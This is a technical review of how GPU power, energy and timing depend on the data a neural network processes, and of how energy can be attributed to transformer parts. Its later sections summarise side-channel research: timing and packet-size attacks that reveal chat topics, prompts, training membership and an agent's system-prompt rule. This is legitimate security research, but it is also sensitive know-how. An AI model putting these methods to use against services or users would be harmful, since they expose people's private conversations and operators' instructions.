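When a GPU reaches its power limit, the firmware lowers the clock frequency, and usually the voltage, until power is back within the limit. This is called throttling. Because of it, the same difference in the values being processed can change the measured power on one machine and the running time on another.

Suppose a hypothetical GPU has a power limit of 300 watts and draws 100 watts of static power, and a multiplication takes 10 milliseconds at full clock. One set of values draws 150 watts of dynamic power, for a total of 250 watts. Another set draws 200 watts, for a total of 300. Neither total exceeds the limit, so both multiplications take 10 milliseconds and only the power differs.

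A more varied set of values would need 250 watts of dynamic power, for a total of 350, which exceeds the limit. If the firmware lowers only the frequency, it has to cut the frequency to 80%, and the multiplication takes 12.5 milliseconds. If it lowers the voltage in the same proportion as the frequency, dynamic power falls with the cube of the frequency. A cut to about 93% is then enough, and the multiplication takes about 10.8 milliseconds. In either case the meter reads 300 watts, the same as for the values that just reached the limit.

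Energy is power multiplied by time, so it reflects some differences that power or time alone would miss. In the comparison by Bhalachandra and colleagues, 67% more power for about 4% more time comes to about 74% more energy. But energy also depends on the clock, because each bit flip uses less energy at the lower voltage that comes with a slower clock. In the invented example, processing the most varied values would use 3.5 joules without a power limit and about 3.2 with it, compared with 3.0 for the set that only just reached the limit, so throttling would hide more than half of the difference between the two sets.

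In *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU*, Ujeniya shows that the numbers being multiplied can change either a GPU's speed or its power draw. He multiplied matrices filled with random numbers, steadily increasing numbers or a single constant. An A40 ran at its 300-watt limit in all three cases, but its average clock frequency differed, so the constant matrices finished fastest and the random ones slowest. An A100 kept the same speed and the same 1,410-megahertz clock throughout, and only its power draw differed. An H100 that its operators had capped at 500 watts, below its rated 700, behaved like the A40.

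On the A40, the amount of data fetched from memory also changed with the values in the matrices, although the program and matrix sizes were identical. The random matrices, which ran at the lowest clock, caused the least memory traffic. Ujeniya suggests that at a lower clock the threads more often found their data in the chip's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Memory traffic did not differ on the A100, where the clock stayed constant, which supports his explanation. Counts of hardware events can therefore also depend on the numbers being processed.

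Ordinary processors can behave in the same way. In *DGEMM performance is data-dependent*, Cornebize and Legrand (2019) found that matrix multiplication was slowest with random values, faster with a steadily increasing sequence and fastest with a constant. The processors' clock frequencies rose in the same order. They discovered the effect because their predictions of a program's running time did not match the measured times. To test whether bit flips were responsible, they gave all the random numbers the same final bits and increased the number of shared bits from one experiment to the next. The more bits the numbers shared, the higher the clock frequency and the shorter the running time. This is better evidence for bit flips than a comparison of random and constant matrices, because it changes the similarity of the bits step by step.

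The effect of matrix content appeared on only five of the nine computer clusters that Cornebize and Legrand tested, and they could not explain the difference. A relation between values and time measured on one processor may therefore not exist on another.

### An unexplained difference on a newer GPU

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences in time. The paper comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation that trains open language models. It compared two ways of moving tokens between experts, and one appeared to speed up the experts' matrix multiplications. However, one version had normal random weights, while the other was reading whatever was in an unused area of memory. The advantage disappeared when both used the same kind of weights.

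They then reproduced the effect on a B300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, without running a model. They tested a single large multiplication and a grouped multiplication, which performs several smaller ones together, as an MoE layer does for its experts. In both tests, they changed only the values of the weights.

| Weight values | Grouped multiplication | Single multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
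| Random, uniform distribution | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random sign, same size | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| One constant | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Compared with normal random weights, the grouped multiplication took 16% less time when the weights differed only in sign, 34% less when they all had the same nonzero value, and 39% less when they were all zero. The single multiplication was 21% faster with zeros, but took almost the same time with a nonzero constant as with random weights.

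Throttling is a plausible explanation, but it is unclear whether the GPU reached its power limit in the test with different values. That test consisted of five timed calls of 19 to 32 milliseconds each, and nobody recorded the power or the clock frequency during them. In a separate test with very large grouped multiplications, Tao and colleagues found the GPU at its power limit in 99.3% of readings. As the multiplications grew, the typical clock frequency fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, and the speed fell by almost the same proportion. However, that test varied only the size of the matrices, not their contents.

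Tao and colleagues also considered whether the GPU might have compressed the repetitive data in memory, but found no evidence of it. They did not isolate a cause, and they caution that the percentages describe a single run, not GPUs of this type in general. They advise using the same weights in every comparison of speed.

Throttling also depends on things other than the numbers being processed. *FinGraV* (2024), which presents a method for measuring GPU power over very short periods, reports that the first few runs of a large multiplication can push power so high that the firmware lowers the clock. *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019) reports that a card lowered its clock further and further as it warmed up, to stay within its power limit. At 85°C, separate overheating protection cut the clock more sharply. A slow run could therefore mean that the numbers were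 varied, that the run came early in a series or that the card was hot.

### Working back from power to activity

Low power is a poor sign that units are inactive. Zeros reduce power, but so do repeated values, similar values and some orderings of the values. The GPU executes every multiplication in all these cases. A layer in which every unit outputs the same large number could draw similar power to one in which every unit outputs zero.

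High power is no more informative than low power. Bhalachandra and colleagues tested matrices in which half the entries were zero, varying only how the zeros were arranged. The GPU's power draw still ranged up to that for a matrix without zeros, so nobody could have inferred from a power reading how many entries were zero, let alone which ones.

Correlation power analysis avoids this problem on a microcontroller by predicting the switching that each candidate value would cause. Such predictions are much harder to make for a whole GPU. According to Bhalachandra and colleagues, the A100 has 3,456 arithmetic units of the kind they tested, each with 192 input bits that may flip from one cycle to the next, and some flips use more energy than others. Each unit also alternates between many threads. The researchers found it very difficult to work out which matrices would produce a given amount of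 switching, even with full control over the matrices' contents. An observer who wants to infer activations must work backwards from power to values, with far less information.

All these GPU experiments also used artificial matrices. They show that the numbers being processed can affect power, but they don't measure how much power varies between real prompts, which may be small. In the model that Zhu and colleagues studied, the share of activations that were zero barely changed from one batch of text to the next. If power depended only on that share, it would be almost impossible to tell the batches apart by their power use. Individual tokens may differ more than batches, which average over many tokens.

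A direct test would keep the model, the GPU and its settings the same, vary only the prompt, and compare the power readings with activations recorded by software. It would also record the clock frequency and temperature, and run the prompts repeatedly in random order so that gradual warming of the card did not look like a difference between prompts. A reliable difference in power between prompts would show only that the overall pattern of numbers had changed. To link it to strong activation, the experimenter would have to show that power rose or fell with the size of the activations on prompts not used to find that relationship.

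### Chips that skip zeros

The link between energy and activity can be much closer on hardware designed to take advantage of zeros. Some chips hold a multiplier's inputs still when one of them is zero, which saves switching energy but no time. Others skip the multiplication and save both. The A100 did neither in the experiments by Bhalachandra and colleagues, where random values still passed through the arithmetic units when the other input was zero.

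Neuromorphic chips have designs that borrow from the nervous system. In an event-driven design, a unit sends a message to the units that depend on it only when its output is non-zero, so the amount of work depends on how many units have a non-zero output for a given input.

*Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025) reports measurements on Loihi 2, a neuromorphic research chip made by Intel that consists of many small cores. The experiments varied how many activations were zero in each layer of PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, and S5, a network that processes sequences. In a synaptic operation, a core applies one weight to one incoming message. Running time rose linearly with the number of synaptic operations on the busiest core, and energy was also well correlated with that number.

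This relation is much closer than any shown for GPU power, but it has limits. If one core performs 1,000 operations, the running time is much the same whether the other cores perform 900 or 100. Below a certain number of operations, something else limits the chip's speed, and further zeros no longer shorten the running time. In S5, the experimenters also removed some weights, which reduces the number of operations just as inactive units do. Inferring activity from running time therefore requires knowing the network's weights and how they are spread over the cores.

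The size of an activation also doesn't affect the number of messages. An output of 0.1 causes as many messages as an output of 100, so time and energy reflect how many units are above zero and how many connections those units have.

Even when activity and energy use are closely linked, a power meter may not be the right instrument for detecting activity. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* treats Loihi 2 as drawing roughly constant power, so the energy used per token depends almost entirely on how long the token takes. A power meter would then give nearly the same reading for a network with many active units as for one with few, and the difference would appear in the timing instead. The paper's estimates for language models with few active units come from calculations based on measurements of a dense model, not from direct measurements. In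 these calculations, the chip works through the blocks one after another when it generates text, so their times add up. If two blocks of the same size had 10% and 30% of their units active, the token would take as long as if both had 20%, so the total time could not show which block was busier.

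## Dividing a transformer's measured energy among its parts

A GPU's power sensor measures only the whole card's power, and it is far slower than the computation. To estimate how much energy an attention or feed-forward block uses, some researchers run one component repeatedly until the sensor can register it, and others add up separately measured parts. Both methods estimate the energy a component typically uses, rather than what it did with a particular prompt.

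### What NVIDIA's sensor reports

Most researchers read the sensor through NVML or through nvidia-smi, a command-line program that uses it. In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested these readings on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern. For the 20 cards they had at hand, they also placed an external meter between the power supply and the card, taking 5,000 readings a second.

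Modern cards pass their supply current through a small resistor and measure the voltage across it. Resistors differ slightly, so the error in the reported power is a percentage of the true power. Yang and colleagues found that the error was usually within 5%, or 35 watts at 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gives a flat 5 watts. But on any one card, the reported power rose almost exactly in proportion to the true power. The readings are therefore fairly safe for comparing two tasks on the same GPU, but not for comparing two GPUs.

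Timing is the bigger problem. Each value is an average over a period called the window, and new values appear only at fixed intervals.

| GPU and setting | Time between new values | Averaging window |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations (e.g. V100) | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" setting | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default setting | 100 ms | 1 second |
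| RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, "instant" setting | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, default setting | 100 ms | 1 second |

The default also depends on the driver version. One 2023 version changed it from one second to 100 milliseconds on cards like the RTX 3090, and later versions changed it back.

The power sensor on an A100 measures only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues ran the same operation four times within 325 milliseconds, nvidia-smi gave values between 80 and 200 watts. Users can't align the 25-millisecond window with their program, because the averaging starts when the machine boots.

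These problems persist on newer hardware. On the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading included the CPU's power and covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that NVML's one-second averages are too coarse for the short periods in which a model writes its answer. The study instead calculates the energy used in a period by subtracting NVML's running energy total at the start from the total at the end.

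*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports similar limits in AMD's sensors, whose readings lag behind a change in power and then take time to settle. For each phase of a program, the paper defines a "confidence window" during which the reading is close to the true steady power. A phase that ends before the reading settles has no confidence window.

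### Why a reading can't be assigned to a layer

The A100's power sensor averages over a 25-millisecond window. Suppose the GPU runs a 32-layer model and each layer takes 0.25 milliseconds. The window then covers 100 layer executions, or slightly more than three passes through the model. The sensor does not measure the next 300 executions.

A single layer would account for three or four of the 100 executions, so if it drew 360 watts instead of 300, the reading would rise by about 2 watts. The rise would be the same whether the extra power came from layer 5 or layer 20.

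With a faster external meter, such as the one *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes, an observer could match parts of the power trace to layers. But a meter on the power supply still measures the whole card, including its static power and every operation running at that moment. On-board sensors are more convenient, but *PowerSensor3* notes that they are so slow that researchers have lengthened their test programs by several orders of magnitude.

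### Repeating one component

Repetition helps even when measuring a whole program. Yang and colleagues recommend running the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds, in each of four separate trials. On a GPU like the A100, they add eight short pauses so that different parts of the program fall within the window. They also discard readings taken while power is still rising. These steps reduced the average energy error for nine test programs from 39% to about 5%, and most of the remaining error came from the resistor.

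Arafa, ElWazir and colleagues (2020), in *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs*, measured the energy of single instructions by repeating them. For division, they ran a loop of five divisions a million times, then ran the loop without the divisions. They subtracted the second energy measurement from the first and divided the difference by the number of divisions. They also had to mark exactly when the program started and stopped. One test of additions ran for only 0.28 seconds, but the GPU took about 22 seconds to leave its resting power and return to it.

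Jain, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Transformers*, applied the idea to the parts of a transformer. They ran a model once and saved the input to each component. They then ran one component by itself on its saved input, 10,000 times without a pause, and calculated

energy per run = (energy reading at the end − energy reading at the start) / N,

where N is the number of runs. Suppose a component uses 50 millijoules (thousandths of a joule, where a joule is one watt for one second) and the difference between the readings is off by 500 millijoules. A single run would tell the experimenter nothing. Over 10,000 runs, the same error comes to 0.05 millijoules per run, or 0.1%. Because the component runs without a pause, power also stays roughly steady, so it matters much less which moments the sensor samples. A sensor that reads 5% too low will still give a result that is 5% too low.

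Jain and colleagues measured 15 models in this way. Eight were models such as BERT, which process text but don't generate it, and the others included Llama 3.2 3B and one MoE model, GPT-OSS-20B. They ran 20 trials of each measurement. The results varied more for components that used less energy. The standard deviation averaged 34% of the measured energy for components that used 1 to 5 millijoules, 9% for those that used 5 to 20, and about 1% for those that used more than 70.

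They also checked whether the parts of a layer added up to the whole. The agreement was very close for GPT-OSS-20B (energy in millijoules):

| | 8 input tokens | 128 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block | 53.3 | 100.7 |
| Feed-forward block, with its experts | 685.4 | 1,046.2 |
| Normalisation | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Sum of the parts | 748.0 | 1,161.5 |
| Whole layer, measured separately | 731.9 | 1,157.2 |
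| Sum as a share of the whole | 102.2% | 100.4% |

For most other models, the parts' energies added up to more than 90% of the layer's energy. The exception was ALBERT, a small model that uses the same weights in every layer, where the parts accounted for only 73% to 84%. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because ALBERT stores its token vectors compactly. This explanation is unconvincing, because the model looks up those vectors before its first layer begins.

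They report similar coverage for whole models, but from a different test. They multiplied the measured energy of one complete layer by the number of layers, then added the energy of the steps before and after the layers. This tests whether the energy of the layers adds up to the model's total, not whether the energy of the attention and feed-forward blocks does. It also assigns every layer the same energy, so it can't show whether one layer was busier than another.

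Both checks compare the GPU sensor's readings with each other, so they can reveal missing energy but not a scaling error. If the sensor reads 5% low, it does so for both the parts and the whole, and the parts' percentage of the whole stays the same.

### Building a total from parts

The parts of a computation don't always run one after another, so adding their energies can count some of the energy twice. Chowdhury, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Calculus*, propose rules for avoiding this. They describe each part of a computation by an "energy signature", whose main terms are

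E = s × T + d.

Here s is the GPU's static power, T is the running time, and d is the dynamic energy that the work adds. The signature also includes the measurement uncertainty and the measurement conditions, such as clock frequency and temperature.

If two parts run one after the other, their energies add. If they run at the same time on one GPU, the GPU draws its static power only once, for as long as the longer part takes:

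E = s × max(T₁, T₂) + d₁ + d₂

Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the rules with an attention layer of Llama 3.2 3B during training on two A100s. The layer starts with a normalisation and a matrix multiplication, which together take 1.55 milliseconds. For the next 2.77 milliseconds, the GPUs compute attention while exchanging results. The layer takes 4.32 milliseconds in total, and each GPU draws 60 watts of static power, so the static energy is 120 watts × 4.32 milliseconds, or 0.518 joules.

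Measuring the three parts separately and adding the results would count the overlapping period twice. The total time would be 7.09 milliseconds and the static energy 0.851 joules, which is 64% too high. The measured energy of the whole layer was 3.32 joules, so this mistake alone would inflate the total by about 10%.

The remaining 2.80 joules are dynamic energy, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't divide this energy among the parts. Their example therefore shows how to count static energy correctly but doesn't test whether the parts add up to the measured total. They present the work as theory and leave experiments for later.

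*Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (Shokoufa, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, predicting the energy of each part from the model's dimensions. It first estimates the energy of matrix multiplication, softmax and normalisation, using formulas with coefficients fitted to the data. A small neural network turns these estimates into predictions for attention and feed-forward blocks, and another combines those into a prediction for the whole model. On an H100, the error for Llama 3 8B was below 5%.

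Shokoufa and colleagues needed the neural networks because the main operations don't account for all the energy. Some goes to rearranging data, starting each operation and waiting for others to finish. The networks learned corrections for this missing energy, so the method's accuracy is not evidence that the operations' energies simply add up to the total.

### When the parts don't add up

The close agreement for GPT-OSS-20B came from repeatedly running both the parts and the whole layer in steady conditions. In ordinary use, the energy a part uses can depend on what runs alongside it and what ran before it.

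Operations that run at the same time share the GPU's memory and cache. Chowdhury and colleagues expect them to have little effect on each other until a shared resource reaches its capacity, and a rapidly growing effect after that. Suppose three operations each need 40% of the available memory bandwidth. Any two need only 80%, so they can run together with little effect on each other. All three need 120% and will slow one another down, which an experimenter who tested only pairs would miss.

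A chip's temperature changes over seconds, while a layer runs in a fraction of a millisecond. A warmer chip leaks more current, so a layer can use more energy because of work that finished long before the layer started. If the chip gets hot enough to throttle, the layer's running time changes as well.

Layers can also differ in measured energy because of when they run. *Tensor-Aware Energy Accounting* (2023) divided BERT's energy among its layers and found that the share per layer rose until the fifth layer and then levelled off, even though all the layers have the same structure. The paper links the first layers' lower energy use to their early position in the run. Someone who treated energy as a sign of activity could easily have concluded that the later layers were more active.

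Measuring a component by running it thousands of times in a row can underestimate its energy use, because some of its weights may already be in the GPU's cache. In an ordinary pass, the other layers' weights could displace them, and the GPU would have to use more energy to fetch them from main memory again. In most of the models that Jain and colleagues tested, the whole model used somewhat more energy than its separately measured layers combined. Caching could explain the difference, but so could uncounted work between the layers.

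Errors of this kind add up across components. If each of 100 components uses 1 millijoule more in the full model than it does alone, the total is off by 100 millijoules. Random errors of 1 millijoule each would partly cancel, typically leaving the total off by only about 10 millijoules. Repeating the measurements won't correct the larger error, because the components use the same extra energy every time. In such cases, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend measuring a larger group of components as one unit, which gives a more accurate total but no longer shows how the energy divides within the group.

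### Why operation counts are a weak guide to energy

Dividing the energy in proportion to each component's additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations (FLOPs), can be very inaccurate, though it would be much simpler. In Jain and colleagues' measurements of Qwen2.5-3B, increasing the input from 1 token to 512 raised the number of operations 512-fold, from 6.17 billion to 3,160 billion, but raised the energy only 3.2-fold, from 4.3 to 13.9 joules.

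One reason is that moving data also takes energy. Consider a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix of two-byte numbers. To multiply one token's vector by this matrix, the GPU performs about 34 million operations and moves about 34 million bytes, nearly all of them weights. With 512 tokens, it performs 512 times as many operations but can use the same weights for every token. If it reads each number only once, it moves about 42 million bytes, or 1.25 times as many. An estimate based only on operations would therefore assign the second calculation 512 times as much energy, although much of the energy for moving the weights was already needed with one token.

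Starting an operation on a GPU also has a fixed cost. Jain and colleagues describe a component's energy as

E ≈ E₀ + k × (number of operations),

where E₀ is the fixed part and k is the extra energy per operation. Their measurements of Qwen2.5-3B's attention block, taken without reusing earlier results, fit this fairly well. A line through the values for 1 and 512 tokens has a fixed part of about 28 millijoules and a slope of about 6 millijoules per billion operations. It comes within 8% of all five measurements in between. With 1 token the fixed part is almost the whole cost, and with 512 tokens it is still about a third.

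The value of k also differs between components. Jain and colleagues found that attention used more energy per operation than feed-forward blocks, probably because it has several stages and accesses memory less regularly. Dividing a model's energy among its components in proportion to their operation counts would therefore underestimate attention's share.

A component can use different amounts of energy for the same number of operations. In Gemma 3 4B, one version of attention used 85.8 millijoules for 256 tokens. After software combined some of its small steps into larger ones, it used 58.8 millijoules, or 31% less, for almost the same arithmetic. Newer methods of estimating energy therefore include more than operation counts. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) adds an estimate of memory traffic, and *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) also includes a term for how efficiently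 the hardware is working.

### Average cost and activity on one input

In GPT-OSS-20B, the feed-forward block used about 90% of a layer's energy for 128 tokens. This figure measures the energy used to execute the block, and it would probably be similar for any other prompt of the same length. It doesn't measure how much the block contributed to the model's answer or show that the block was unusually active.

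A fixed percentage also can't show how much energy each part used during a new prompt. Suppose a GPU uses 100 joules for one prompt and 110 for another. Assigning 90% of each total to the feed-forward blocks gives 90 and 99 joules, but this assumes that the split is the same for both prompts. The extra 10 joules could have come entirely from attention.

The average energy per prompt also depends on other users' prompts, because a GPU often processes several at once. Jain and colleagues found that it fell by about 40–45% when Llama 3.2 3B processed two prompts together, and by up to 80% with larger batches. The model still performs the same calculations for each prompt, so a fall in energy per prompt could simply mean that the GPU had become busier.

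MoE models are more promising, since the choice of experts changes which weights the GPU uses. But an average energy figure usually doesn't show which experts were chosen. Shokoufa and colleagues estimate the energy used by one representative expert and give their neural network the number of experts and how many the router picks, so their prediction doesn't depend on which ones it picks.

In principle, an experimenter could use the repetition method to compare two prompts by saving a component's inputs from each, running the component thousands of times on each set and comparing the energy used. In a dense model, with the input length and conditions held constant, any reliable difference would come from the values being processed. However, anyone with enough access to save the inputs and run the component alone can also record its activations directly. An outside observer can only repeat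 the whole prompt, which runs every layer and gives a single energy total for all of them.

Energy is an even poorer guide to how much a part contributes. Shemiranifar could skip some layers without lowering a model's score on one test, but those layers perform the same operations as their neighbours, so they should use about as much energy.

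## Inferring the path of a computation from its timing

A dense model takes nearly the same time for any two texts of equal length, but developers often save time by letting a model do less work on easy inputs. The running time then carries information about the path of the computation, meaning which steps the model ran.

### Models that do less work on some inputs

An early-exit network makes provisional predictions at intermediate points called exits. If the probability of the most likely answer at an exit is above a threshold, the network returns that answer and doesn't run the remaining layers.

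Other models skip some of their middle layers. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) lists this among several methods that make running time depend on the input. Storing the weights at lower precision speeds up every input equally, so the speedup gives no information about the path.

When a model reads a prompt, its attention blocks compute vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use. A server can also save work by keeping these vectors in a KV cache and reusing them for another prompt that starts the same way, so the answer begins sooner. The delay before an answer therefore depends partly on what the server processed earlier. In *Time Will Tell* (2024), Song and colleagues used delays from shared caches to recover prompts similar to those of other users.

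In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The process then repeats.

Suppose the small model takes 2 milliseconds per token and drafts five tokens, and the large model takes 20 milliseconds to check them. Each round takes 30 milliseconds. If the large model accepts all five tokens, each token takes 6 milliseconds. If it rejects the first, the round yields only one token in the same 30 milliseconds. The large model runs all its layers in both cases, so the time per token shows how often it accepted the small model's tokens, not which layers ran.

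### Telling two paths apart

Suppose a network has exits after layers 12 and 24, and each layer takes 0.5 milliseconds, so an input takes either 6 or 12 milliseconds. If the measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, an observer can set a threshold at 9 milliseconds and classify anything faster as an early exit. The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations from either true time, so 6.7% of single readings are misclassified. Averaging four readings of the same input halves the standard deviation to 1 millisecond, which puts the threshold three standard deviations from either true time and reduces the error to about 0.1%.

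Averaging can't distinguish two paths that take the same time. If the network skipped layers 5 to 8 for one input and layers 13 to 16 for another, both would take 10 milliseconds, and more readings would only make that measurement more precise. The same applies to two experts of equal size in an MoE model.

Where the paths differ in length, the inference can be very reliable. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, used the running time to identify which exit a network took, with over 99% accuracy. If a network stopped after layer 12, layers 13 to 24 can't have contributed to its answer, but the timing doesn't show which of the first 12 layers did.

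Inferring something about the input from the exit is harder. Akinsanya and Brennan reported the first timing channels in networks of this kind in 2024, and studied whether timing revealed an input's category. *FedLeaks* (2026) notes that not all such networks are vulnerable. Tian and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers so that pictures with a chosen property, such as showing a young person, tended to leave at a particular exit. Averaged over ten properties, 79% of the pictures they flagged had the property, and they flagged 71% of the pictures that had it. The errors came mainly from the imperfect link between the property and the exit, since the timing identified the exit almost perfectly.

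### The wake-up delay of a matrix unit

Besides total running time, an observer can use the delay in waking an idle hardware unit. Some recent Intel server processors have a matrix-multiplication unit, called AMX, in each core. To save power, the processor switches the unit off in stages when it is idle, and waking it takes time. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues found in *GATEBLEED* (2025) that a single multiplication took about 50 clock cycles if the unit had just been in use, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after successively longer pauses. A program on the same core can therefore find out how recently the unit was active by timing a multiplication of its own, without timing the neural network.

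They tested several other explanations. The five stages remained when they fixed the clock frequency, turned off the processor's automatic speed boost, changed the power limit or varied the numbers being multiplied. Disabling the core's ordinary sleep states made no difference either, although one enhanced sleep state kept the unit from reaching its deepest stage. The processor's average power also fell in steps, from 142.1 watts with the unit awake to 138.5 watts at the deepest stage. These results are good evidence that the delay comes from the unit's own power management.

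Kalyanapu and colleagues then used the delay to infer the path through small models they had built. One was an MoE model whose router chose between two experts, each itself a transformer. The larger expert had 24 layers, and the researchers varied the depth of the smaller one.

| Difference in depth | Accuracy in identifying the expert |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 7 layers | 98% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
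| 5 layers | 90% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the method no longer worked at a difference of two layers. In most MoE models, the experts in a layer are the same size. The experiment therefore shows that the delay can reveal how much computation the chosen expert did, but not that it can identify one expert among 128 of the same size.

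One test used a six-layer image classifier that could exit early after the second layer. The early exit and the full path took essentially the same total time, so running time couldn't distinguish them. The matrix unit's wake-up delay identified the path with 99.72% accuracy over 20,000 trials, because the delay depends on how recently the unit ran, not on total running time. When the exit skipped only two layers instead of four, the two groups of readings overlapped noticeably.

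Their last model was a 24-layer transformer with an exit after layer 12, as in the example above. They identified the exit with 100% accuracy. Models tend to be more confident about inputs from their training data, so they used the exit to guess whether an input had been part of that data, and were right 81% of the time. Some inputs that were not in the training data also produce confident predictions, and better timing measurements would not remove the errors they cause.

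The method requires running a program on the same core as the model, and it shows only that the matrix unit ran recently, not which layer used it or what values it computed. Keeping the unit permanently awake would remove the signal, but doing so raised power use by up to 12%.

### Timing a language model over the network

Most chat services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text, but someone monitoring the connection can see when each packet arrives. Carlini and Nasr tested whether these times reveal anything about the conversation.

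The researchers first tested five methods of speeding up text generation, including speculative decoding, on a server they controlled. They asked for either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order, and fixed the number of tokens to keep the answer's length from revealing the request. A classifier trained on 100 runs could tell the two requests apart almost every time with all five methods. In a harder test, it distinguished conversations about medical advice from conversations about programming with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after several exchanges, depending on the method.

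Carlini and Nasr then timed commercial models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote its first 100 tokens equally fast for easy and hard requests. A later preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy ones. This is strong evidence that the amount of processing had come to depend on the text. But they didn't know which methods OpenAI used, so they couldn't tell what path the computation had taken.

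Packet arrival times also don't always match the times at which the model produced tokens. Carlini and Nasr's classifier was right only 60% of the time with Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. When they estimated the number of tokens from the packet's size and corrected the times, accuracy rose to 100% for two known requests. Using both packet times and sizes on the ChatGPT website, they identified the topic from two options in about 80% of cases and the language from ten options in just under half.

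Later work suggests that packet sizes often reveal more than arrival times. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, ran Llama 3 8B with speculative decoding on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Arrival times gave 14.4% accuracy and packet sizes 77.6%, compared with 2% for random guessing. A correct draft produces several tokens in one round, and if the server sends them together, the packet is larger. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that this isn't a pure timing measurement.

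Telling 50 questions apart is also much harder than telling two apart, so the 14.4% doesn't contradict Carlini and Nasr's results. In both studies, the classifier mostly had to recognise answers to questions it had been trained on. Accuracy on the most recognisable method that Wei and colleagues tested fell from about 100% to 40% when users asked reworded versions of the training questions.

### Inferring an agent's instructions from a shared GPU

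In speculative decoding, timing changes with how predictable the text is. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler effect on timing, from an instruction the model had read before the measurement began. They studied an agent, a language model that can take actions such as deleting files or sending messages. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, contained one of two rules: ask the user before taking a consequential action, or take the action first.

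The agent ran on the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two rules had the same number of tokens, and the model had already cached their keys and values. During the measurement, the model processed only a task description, which was identical under both rules.

However, the stored rule affected the vectors computed for the task, and the router used these vectors to choose experts. The software ran each selected expert separately, so the model took longer when the router chose more distinct experts. A second program on the same GPU repeatedly timed a small computation of its own. The GPU switched between the two programs, so this computation took longer whenever the agent's model was busy. The length of these slow periods showed how long the model worked on each task.

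Fu and colleagues recorded each task under both known rules, then compared new recordings with these references to decide which rule was in force. In their largest study, they fixed the analysis in advance and saved their predictions before seeing the correct answers. Accuracy was 94.17% on tasks for which the user had not approved the action, and 91.08% over all 1,200 decisions.

The evidence that routing caused the difference comes from a smaller experiment with 24 tasks. In every task, the rule that led the model to use more distinct experts also led to a longer running time. The difference in the number of distinct experts correlated with the difference in time at 0.78. This is an association, and the rule could also have affected the timing in other ways. But when Fu and colleagues took the rule out of the prompt and had a separate program apply it after the model had finished, their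 classifier did no better than guessing, which shows that the signal came from the rule's effect on the model's computation.

The inferred rule is part of the model's input, not a component or a path. It changes the path by changing which experts run. The timing roughly reflects how much work the experts did, but it doesn't identify any of them or show that they contributed to the decision.

The rule is also distinct from the agent's behaviour. On some tasks, both rules led to the same decision, for example because the user had already approved the action. Fu and colleagues still identified the rule in 88.82% of those cases, compared with 91.98% where the decisions differed. They checked separately that the rules worked as intended, and in one experiment 94 of 96 actions followed the rule in force.

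The result also depends on the software. Many servers use programs that combine the work of the selected experts into a fixed sequence of operations. Fu and colleagues found that one such program launched the same 216 operations at each of 360 steps. This is a reason to expect a weaker timing signal from these programs, but it is not a direct test, because those steps came from writing an answer and the timing experiment measured the reading of a task.

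### What else changes the timing

Random delays on a network matter less if the observer can repeat the measurement. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 30,000 clock cycles on a busy network, while the wake-up delay was at most 20,000 cycles. If the noise were normally distributed, a single reading would be wrong about 37% of the time, but the average of 500 readings would almost never be wrong. They transmitted a signal over this network at one bit every 15 seconds. But they produced that signal deliberately, and an ordinary user rarely sends the same prompt 500 times.

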